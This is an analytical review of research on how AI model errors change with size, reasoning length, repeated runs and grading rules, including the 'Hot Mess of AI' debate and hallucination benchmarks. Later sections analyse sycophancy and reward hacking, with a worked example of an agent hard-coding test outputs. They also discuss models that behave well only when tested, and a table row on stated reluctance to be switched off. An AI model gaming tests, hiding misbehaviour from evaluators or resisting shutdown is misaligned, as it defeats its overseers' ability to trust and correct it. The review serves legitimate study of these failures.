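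*Know When to Stop* (2026) plots accuracy against length for 960 attempts at competition mathematics by a model with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy drops sharply as attempts get longer, and the paper concludes that the additional computation is largely unproductive. The chart can't support that conclusion, because harder problems probably led to longer attempts.

In November 2026, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin) divided the change in accuracy into the part due to answers changing within a chain and the part due to some chains finishing before others. In six reasoning models working on mathematics, accuracy fell because some chains finished earlier than others. The chains that continued kept their answers or improved them.

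Gema and colleagues avoided part of this problem by ranking attempts at the same question by length, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the results they got when models chose how long to reason. But an attempt that goes wrong early may still run longer than one that goes well. This may have happened with DeepSeek R1. On the counting task with five irrelevant statements, its accuracy fell from 70% in the shortest attempts to 30% in the longest, but it didn't fall like this when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both cases, which is much better evidence that the reasoning itself did harm.

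More thinking can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues looked at 379 points where a small DeepSeek model would have answered correctly if stopped, and found that continuing lowered its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. Because they looked only at points where the model was already right, accuracy could not rise, and the figure leaves out any wrong answers that more thinking would have corrected.

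*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports larger losses. In the six reasoning models tested, between 41% and 74% of the thinking came after accuracy had peaked, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. Some of this gap may be noise, since the highest of many noisy measurements is usually above the true value. Most of the late steps changed nothing, so the clearest drawback of overthinking is wasted computation.

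Where longer reasoning really does harm, a higher budget cannot buy more safety. *The Deterministic Horizon* mentions an explanation in which each step carries its own risk of error. Suppose, as before, that a system starts with a 50% chance of error and halves it about every seven steps, but that every step now also adds 0.1 percentage points. The chance of error after n steps is then

0.5 exp(−n/10) + 0.001n

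The chance of error is lowest after 39 steps, at 4.9%. If extra steps added no risk, a system whose errors cost $10,000 each should take 131 steps, but here that would raise the chance of error to 13%. Even if computation were free, it would be best to stop at 39 steps and catch the remaining errors another way, such as by checking the answer with a separate program.

### Do models reason longer where it helps?

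A model that used its computation well would think longer on problems where that improved the answer. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested this with a puzzle about switches. Each trial shows which of several switches are on and whether a light comes on. Two of the switches control the light by a known rule, and the task is to find them. A solver can check one pair of switches after another, or go through the trials and eliminate pairs that don't fit.

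Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 such puzzles to two DeepSeek and two Qwen models. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few switches and turned to elimination when there were more. DeepSeek R1, which was trained in long reasoning, wrote more when there were more switches or trials, and it stayed almost perfectly accurate. DeepSeek V3, which lacked that training, did worse as switches were added under the XOR rule, where the light comes on if exactly one of the two switches is on. When V3 had to answer without any reasoning, its accuracy quickly dropped towards chance, so thinking time clearly reduces errors on this task.

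The models used elimination less under XOR than under simpler rules such as AND, where both switches have to be on. Hu and colleagues explain this as a sensible choice because, they say, a trial under XOR rules out fewer pairs. But with random trials it rules out more. On average, an XOR trial rules out half of the wrong pairs, while an AND trial rules out at most three eighths. The models' choice may still have been sensible, because elimination is easier to carry out under AND. If the light is on, the solver can discard every switch that is off, whereas under XOR they have to keep track of individual pairs.

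Hu and colleagues' evidence shows that the models adapt to the task, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving computation. By Lieder and Griffiths' definition, a resource-rational system makes the best possible trade-off between accuracy and computation. The study neither specifies how to weigh one against the other nor works out the best strategy. Longer puzzles also take more text to write out under almost any strategy, and the researchers themselves suggest that the extra text may reflect the models' difficulty in keeping track of information rather than allocation of effort. The counting task, where longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 less accurate, is a clear case of poor allocation.

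The table shows the main trends by type of error. The thinking-time results come from models released by 2025, except those of Zhou and colleagues, who published in late 2026.

| Type of error | What increased | Trend in errors | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability bias | Size | Falls | Qwen2.5 (2024) |
| Anchoring | Size | Falls in Qwen2.5, no overall change in Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 (2024) |
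| Confirmation, framing, prospect theory and interpretation biases | Size | Falls, then stalls | Qwen2.5 (2024) |
| Representativeness | Size | No fall, though some "errors" are doubtful | Qwen2.5 (2024) |
| Inverse Scaling Prize tasks | Size | Rises, then falls again on six of eleven | GPT-3 and other models up to 2022 |
| Mistakes about images | Size | Falls overall, with local rises | Four open families (2025) |
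| Finding the two switches | Thinking time | Falls | DeepSeek and Qwen3 (2024–2025) |
| Competition mathematics | Thinking time | Falls or stays level within a chain | Six reasoning models (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Counting amid irrelevant details | Thinking time | Rises in Claude Opus 4, level or falling in o3 | Models of 2025 |
| Predicting grades without examples | Thinking time | Rises in some models, falls in one | Models of 2025 |
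| Stated reluctance to be switched off | Thinking time | Rises in Claude Sonnet 4, falls slightly in o3 | Models of 2025 |

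## Repeated runs of the same task: systematic and random error

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software running it usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A single error rate therefore doesn't show whether a model always fails the same questions or occasionally fails each of them. A few tests will expose an agent that always deletes the database after a certain error message, but they will probably miss one that does so once in 1,000 runs. Repeating a task can also help prevent the rare mistake, because a majority vote across runs can override it.

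### Splitting the error of one fixed model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. The systematic error, or squared bias, is what remains after averaging the model's answers. The random error, or variance, comes from the scatter of the answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the random share of the total:

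error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

It is 0 when a model makes the same mistakes on every run, and close to 1 when its average answer is nearly right and most of the error comes from variation between runs.

Hägele and colleagues split error as Gigerenzer and Brighton did, but without the noise term. Gigerenzer and Brighton refitted a method to many samples of data, whereas Hägele and colleagues run one finished model repeatedly. If that model has learned something false from a chance pattern in its training data, it will tend to repeat the mistake on every run, so the mistake counts as systematic. The results from Hägele and colleagues therefore neither support nor undermine the argument that simple rules predict better when data are scarce.

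The simplest case is a test that an agent's code either passes or fails. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the code passes in a share p of the runs, then the average score is p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The squared bias and variance add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. Error-incoherence, the random share of the error, is therefore p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, which is the pass rate on that single test.

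Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence for a whole set of tasks by adding up the random error and dividing it by the total error. Suppose model A has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is random, and model B has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is random. Error-incoherence is 25% for A and 60% for B, yet B has less random error (0.06 against 0.10) and far less systematic error (0.04 against 0.30). A model can therefore have higher error-incoherence and still be better in every respect that a user would care about.

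### Scatter grows with the length of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. These were among the strongest reasoning models then but are now several generations old. The tests were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), SWE-bench (500 real software problems for an agent to fix) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the "random" error there includes the effect of changing the examples as well as chance.

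The random share of error was higher on questions that made the models reason longer and on software tasks that took more actions. Hägele and colleagues found this for every model and type of task, and call it their most robust result. Both kinds of error increased with length, but random error increased faster. On longer software tasks, the agent therefore more often failed tests that it passed in other runs.

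The evidence from the safety questions is patchier. Hägele and colleagues left out the sets of multiple-choice questions that showed no noticeable trend. They also show a case where Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and rejecting disconnection on almost every run, but they chose it for its unusually high variance.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. The calculation assumes that every official answer is right. If one is wrong, a reliable model that gives the correct answer in all 30 runs is marked wrong each time, and these identical errors count as systematic. They matter most on easy questions, where models make few real errors, so they could make easy questions look less "incoherent" than they are.

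Critics also objected that reasoning tends to be longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues had anticipated this and compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length and found that the longer half was almost as accurate as the shorter half, but a much larger share of its error was random. One critic still objected that a long argument may be able to reach more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. Another possibility is that a model happens to reconsider its first idea in some runs, which makes those runs longer and their answers harder to predict.

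Both objections are compatible with the correlation, but they undermine the idea that longer reasoning causes the scatter. Experiments that change the amount of reasoning give better evidence, and their results count against that idea. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved and the random share of error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched only the models' reasoning mode on and off, keeping their parameters fixed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Unusually long reasoning seems to be a useful warning that another run might end differently, but cutting the reasoning short would not necessarily make the model more consistent.

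### Do larger models become less consistent?

The idea behind the research comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. He suspected that more intelligent agents are more of a "hot mess", whereas many arguments about dangerous AI rest on the assumption that they pursue their goals more single-mindedly. He had acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Some ranked them by intelligence, and others by how well a single consistent goal would explain their behaviour. Within each category, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

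Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and noted that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He also pointed out that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of the crow's actions. An early reply, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, found his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

The experiments with language models had mixed results. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, the random share of error fell as models grew. On the hardest fifth, it rose for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, because random error shrank more slowly than systematic error, but it did not rise for Llama 3. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that the share fell for Gemma 3 in the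 other four fifths, and dismisses the rises for Qwen3 as noise.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks had much less systematic error but only somewhat less random error. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. But these networks always chose the most likely token, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The "random" error is the scatter of the end points from 4,096 starting points. A network could produce this scatter even if it made exactly the same mistake every time it ran from a given starting point.

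The strongest objection to the claim about size came in October 2026 from *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), which examined how the main measure works on multiple-choice questions. The measure uses the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It averages the runs by multiplying the probabilities they give each answer, taking a root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A run that names one letter gives the others a probability of almost zero, so the most common answer gets nearly all the probability in the average. If that answer is right, the systematic error vanishes and the measure counts every mistake as random, however rare mistakes are.

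The table shows four invented sets of nine runs on a question with three options. Graham and colleagues calculated the logarithmic figures with the original code. The last column uses the squared-error version of the split, which Hägele and colleagues also report.

| Runs giving the right answer | Runs giving wrong answer B | Runs giving wrong answer C | Random share (logarithmic) | Random share (squared error) |
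|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The first two models are equally consistent, since each gives its most common answer eight times out of nine. Yet the one whose most common answer is right scores as far more "incoherent". Squared error gives less extreme figures for the last two rows but has the same tendency.

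Measuring the random share of errors can make larger models look less consistent when they are actually more consistent. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 50 of 100 questions and gets each of the others right 80% of the time. A large model always gives the same wrong answer to only 5 questions and gets each of the others right 90% of the time. On the logarithmic measure, the random share is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number that are wrong. In one pass through the questions, this is on average 10 out of 60 for the small model, or 17%, and 9.5 out of 14.5 for the large one, or 66%. The share is higher for the large model almost entirely because it makes fewer consistent errors.

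Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the runs on the hardest fifth of MMLU, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, and the same happened on GPQA. This is convincing evidence that the larger models in these families were more consistent.

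Sohl-Dickstein had earlier defended the claim about size by pointing out that two of the three kinds of evidence show a clear rise. But those two are the survey of opinions and the small networks, neither of which involves repeated runs of a language model on the same task. This leaves the more cautious claim that the random share of a model's errors doesn't reliably fall with size, which is true but gives no reason to expect larger models to behave more erratically.

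The objection doesn't explain the result about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions that made them reason longer. Lower accuracy by itself tends to reduce the random share of error, but on these questions that share rose.

### Contradictions in newer models

A model may answer the same question differently without being confused, because the question has two reasonable readings or because the model has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions for which neither explanation seemed plausible, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times, including the 2026 models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Another model then sorted the answers into groups, such that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

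On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, they took the same position in all 20 runs on between 71% and 94% of the questions. The test is deliberately lenient, and Graham and colleagues admit that the questions they consider clear may be the ones these companies train their models to answer consistently. Twenty runs would also usually miss a contradiction that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

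Versions of GPT-4.1 that had received further training on narrow data gave very different results. One, trained to write insecure code, took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. This model also did worse at school mathematics, so the training may simply have damaged it, but other inconsistent versions had lost no mathematical ability.

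All these versions started from the same model, so size can't explain the difference. Two of them had learned politically slanted answers about economics, and mixing an equal number of ordinary examples into their training data made them as consistent as the original. The trials were few, but they suggest that better training data can remove some random error without a larger model or longer reasoning.

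### What averaging can remove

Random error also has a general remedy, which is to run the model several times and combine the answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the random error by E and left the systematic error unchanged, as theory predicts for independent runs.

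Averaging five runs, which takes five times the computation, would reduce model A's random error in the earlier example from 0.10 to 0.02 and its total error from 0.40 to 0.32, a reduction of a fifth. For model B, it would reduce the random error from 0.06 to 0.012 and the total from 0.10 to 0.052, a reduction of nearly half. Error-incoherence is therefore the largest share of a model's error that averaging could ever remove. Five runs remove 80% of that share, but removing 99% takes 100 runs.

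Averaging probabilities is not always an option, because many tasks need a single answer. Developers then usually take a vote among the runs, which can make errors more frequent if the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. A single run is right 40% of the time, a vote among five runs 32% of the time, and a vote among 101 runs only about 2% of the time.

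*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examined hard science problems and found that voting makes small models less accurate on most of them. Neither agreement among a few runs nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens showed which problems to leave out of the vote.

Sometimes repeated runs vary so little that there is hardly any random error to remove. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and a Llama model did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-served group of voters. Treating agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would have been badly misleading. Althoubi's result suggests that agreement is even more misleading when models reason first, because wrong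 answers then agree more often.

Averaging is hardest to apply where random errors do the most damage. As Hägele and colleagues note, an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, four more runs without a deletion would not have undone it. A developer could have the agent propose its next step several times and compare the proposals before carrying one out. This would catch a rare proposal to delete something, but not a mistake that appears in every proposal.

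### Accidents or the wrong goal

*The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that future AIs may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the reactor melts down. They reason that systematic errors would look like the pursuit of a wrong goal and random errors would look like accidents. If errors become more random as tasks get longer, and future AIs take on longer tasks, accidents should make up a larger share of failures.

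RobertM objects that this confuses a technical term with an everyday word. Calling a person "incoherent" means they are muddled and ineffective, but a model with high error-incoherence may hardly ever fail. An agent that destroys data in one run out of 1,000 has an error-incoherence of 0.999 on that test, and in a million runs it would still destroy data about 1,000 times.

A co-author agreed that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the hasty blog post that accompanied the paper, and the team revised it to refer to incoherence in errors. He stood by the paper, arguing that if a model's failures are mostly random, any wrong goal it pursues will at least vary across copies of the model and over time.

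The point about copies is a good one, because a thousand agents that each fail differently are less likely to work towards the same harmful end. The point about time doesn't follow from the measurements, which compare whole runs. An agent could pick one of 20 harmful goals at random when it starts and then pursue it competently until it finishes. Its failures would differ from run to run, so its error-incoherence would be high, yet no single failure would look like an accident. The author who suggested the new term acknowledged that they had not studied whether the errors within one run fit together.

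RobertM also complains that the paper almost ignores models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would have a large systematic error, because it would consistently bring about something other than what people want. That is true in situations where the model misbehaves, but if it behaves well whenever it might be under test, researchers will find no systematic error and will measure only its random mistakes. A high share of random error in tests is therefore poor evidence against deception.

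Systematic error can also come from a lack of skill. The smallest networks that Hägele and colleagues trained missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different goal. Larger networks may have less systematic error only because they are more capable. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends measured in small systems often hold in much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That is a reasonable argument for doing such experiments, but a trend in total error is of little help in determining whether a model's remaining errors come from its goals or its limitations.

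Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries that regulators will build on the accident prediction and overlook a model that drifts steadily away from reality while its answers stay consistent. Such drift would count as systematic error under the formula if someone knew the right answers. Kinne is correct that when a model is in use, unlike on an exam, often nobody does, and measuring consistency alone would then miss the drift.

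Another critic argued that the random share of error combines at least three failures with different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for information it could have found in one step, or weigh everything it knows and still choose badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would test for the first failure, and giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information would test for the second. The critic expected the first to be the most common but ran no experiment. The suggestion is useful, but these failures need not be random. For example, an agent that never checks which database it is connected to will make the same mistake every time the situation comes up.

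Hägele and colleagues divide systematic error into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what people wanted. More capable models may close the first gap and reduce random error, but neither improvement narrows the second gap. If developers reward the wrong thing, the second gap would eventually make up most of the error. Hägele and colleagues believe it was negligible in their tests, where the right answer was clear, so their results can't show how large it is elsewhere. They infer that research on badly chosen training goals becomes relatively more important.

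A badly chosen reward can also produce errors that look random. Suppose a model that doesn't know someone's birthday picks one of 365 dates at random on each run. By the squared-error measure, half of its error is random. But if the right response was "I don't know", it made the same mistake every time by guessing. Averaging the runs would give 365 equally likely dates, which wouldn't help the user, and a majority vote would pick one of them. To stop the guessing, developers have to change how they reward it.

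## Experiments that change what is rewarded

Most tests of language models give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses. If this grading causes some hallucinations, changing it should reduce them without making the model larger.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

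p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero when p + Lp is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. If a right answer is worth $1 to the user and a wrong one costs them $10,000, the model should answer only when it is more than 99.99% sure. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

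Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing some false claims might get a 5 or 6. On SWE-bench, which is made of real software problems, an agent that reports it can't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken fix.

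Some developers do subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. They consider this better than no penalty, but no single threshold suits every use, because a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift.

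They therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model could guess in a quiz and abstain when the penalty is high. They acknowledge a weakness in this proposal, which is that people who ask a chat assistant for help rarely say how sure it should be. A model could do well on such tests by abstaining only when the question states a penalty.

### Four models and four penalties

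To see how grading affects which methods look good, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models of 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

The table shows results for questions that did not mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the reported scores with and without a one-point penalty.

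| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most right answers for each wrong one avoided, but even for that model the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does a little over half as much harm as a right answer does good.

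The check mostly catches random errors, because two answers that contain the same mistake pass it. It also requires running the model three times instead of once. Avoiding these hallucinations therefore takes more computation and means giving up some right answers.

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The check improved every model's score at all four penalties they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). Abstaining is pointless with no penalty, so in that case they used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers. The result shows that developers can score higher by adding a check when the rule is stated, but it doesn't show that the same check is best under every rule.

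At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even with the rule stated, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. In almost every case they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A model can't apply a 90% threshold well if it doesn't know which of its answers are 90% likely to be right. Training might teach it that, but the experiment involved no training. Its evidence about rewards is therefore indirect, and concerns what a developer gains by adopting a remedy. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular scores influence all of development, including the choice of training data and methods. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

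A smaller experiment in the same article comes closer to isolating the incentive because it holds the model fixed. When the questions did not mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. When told that only right answers counted and that it should guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. The stated reward more than tripled its errors, whereas paying Tversky and Kahneman's participants for accuracy did not change their anchoring.

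The instruction barely changed the older model o4-mini's score, which was 20.6% without it and 20.2% with it, because o4-mini was already guessing. GPT-5-mini was therefore slightly more accurate than o4-mini when both guessed, but ranked below it on an ordinary accuracy test. OpenAI's figures, which Kalai and colleagues quote in the company's summary, show a similar pattern. On the SimpleQA questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer model had 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 49 fewer wrong ones. On these figures, the newer model is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right one does good.

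### What a low hallucination rate costs

In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a prominent test that does penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes it as measuring both what models know and whether they abstain when they don't know. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in early results only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. It also reports that accuracy rose with model size but the hallucination rate did not fall. This is what one would expect if size determines how much a model knows and training determines what it does when it doesn't know.

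The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, law and software, and models answer without tools such as web search. It reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The net score is the share right minus the share wrong, so abstaining neither gains nor loses points. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

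The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, not that half of all its answers were false.

The most accurate model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% right and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that its hallucination rate was about 57%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model with fewer than two billion parameters, is third at 8%.

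The tiny model's place on the list shows how little can be learned from the hallucination rate alone. Suppose a hypothetical small model gets 5% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 8%. It gets only 7.6% of all the questions wrong and declines the rest, but about 60% of the answers it gives are false.

The Gemini 4 models can't be much like that small model unless they know very little, but their caution may still have a considerable price. The three highest net scores all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest of these is 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored more than that. A model that gets a share A of the questions right and 4% of the rest wrong has a net score of

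A − 0.04(1 − A)

This is at most 0.64 only if A is at most about 65%. The two Gemini models therefore gave at least 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.2, and gave no complete answer to at least about a third of the questions. Some of that gap may come from less knowledge rather than more abstention. Separating the two would require making the same Gemini model guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

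Which model is better for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right one does. If the Gemini models got 65% right, they got about 1.4% wrong, and they would be preferable to Claude Fable 5.2 whenever that ratio is above about 1.3. If they got only 50% right, the ratio would have to be above about 2.9. The Gemini policy would be much better for medical doses in either case, and worse for a pub quiz.

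Results from two earlier Google models suggest that a model can give far fewer wrong answers with little loss of accuracy. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured accuracy at 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate as 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the successor's was 38 percentage points lower. So wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 23%, while right answers fell by one point. The newer model may also have known more, which would hide some of the right answers it lost by declining more questions, and Google may have changed much else in its training. But a drop this large within one generation is hard to explain by a fixed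 limit on what such models can do.

A test designed to discourage guessing can still reward the wrong thing. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, and its methodology gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or abstains on. Suppose a model gets 79 questions in 100 right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 9. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy rises by a point, which adds 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 57% (12 of 21) to 60% (12 of 20), which subtracts 0.14. The index therefore falls by about 0.04, although the model has become more useful and made no new mistakes.

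Whether or not any company exploits this quirk, it shows how easily a sensible-looking formula can fail to match what its designers want. The formulas used in training are often harder to inspect than this one.

### Learning to please and learning to pass

A factual test has an answer key, but much of an assistant's training depends on which answers people prefer. Sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken belief, can therefore earn the highest reward.

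Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. They recognise the mistake 40% of the time and then prefer the correction; otherwise they prefer the answer that agrees. Agreeing wins 60% of the comparisons, so a model that had to choose one policy for all such cases would always agree. If better-informed raters recognised the mistake 60% of the time, the model would always correct the user. Somewhat better grading can therefore reverse the behaviour that training favours, with no change to the model's size.

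A more capable model could do better by learning which mistakes the raters recognise, correcting those, and agreeing with the rest. It would then win every comparison. It would be less sycophantic, since it would agree with 60% of users' mistakes instead of all of them, but the same raters would find no sycophancy because they can't detect what remains. Capability helps the model predict the grader as well as the truth, which seems to be the strongest reason to doubt that scale alone will remove such errors.

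The doctor models that did worse when a patient believed in a wrong answer may have learned to agree in this way, or they may have reasoned badly about a slanted case history. An experiment would have to change the reward to distinguish between these two explanations.

Reward hacking is the more general name for scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers intended. Imagine an agent that earns a point when its code passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 70% of the time. The agent could instead write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which always passes unless a reviewer notices. If the reviewer notices with probability d and then deducts L points, cheating earns on average

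(1 − d) − dL = 1 − d(1 + L)

Cheating scores higher on average than the honest attempt's 0.7 when d, the share of cheating the reviewer catches, is below 0.3/(1 + L), where L is the number of points deducted for being caught. For honesty to score at least as well, the reviewer has to catch at least 30% of the cheating if there is no deduction, but only 3% if the deduction is 9 points.

A more capable model has less to gain from cheating on the same tasks. If its honest attempts pass 97% of the time, the reviewer needs to catch only 3% of the cheating to remove the incentive, even without a deduction for being caught. But developers tend to give better models harder tasks, on which honest attempts fail again, and a better model may also be better at getting past the reviewer. Reward hacking can therefore become more or less common from one generation to the next, depending on the tasks and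 the reviewing. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a LessWrong post about AI agents doing safety research, mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported agents going to extraordinary lengths to optimise an objective.

These errors don't depend on a shortage of computation. A shortcut may be easier to find than an honest solution, but an agent with unlimited computing power would still earn more by cheating if the reward stayed the same. The errors score well on the measure used in training, unlike anchoring errors, which occur when a person stops adjusting an initial estimate too early.

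### Retraining small models without enlarging them

The most direct test is to keep a model's size fixed, change its training, and see which errors go away. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. It retrained open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

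AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind of failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier studies, proposed training methods, and tested them, using about half an hour of training on a single graphics processor for each attempt. They were not allowed to use a stronger model's answers as training examples, so the improvement could not come from copying such a model.

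Each attempt received a score based on three to five safety tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that the new training achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which means multiplying them and taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, while one that closed 40% on all three would score 40%. With an ordinary average, the first method would have scored higher. The formula matters because the agents optimise whatever it measures, and when they worked on a single test, their gains did not carry over to others.

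In all ten cases, the agents' best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a safety test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in nearly all comparisons under Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. These checks matter because each reported method had the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

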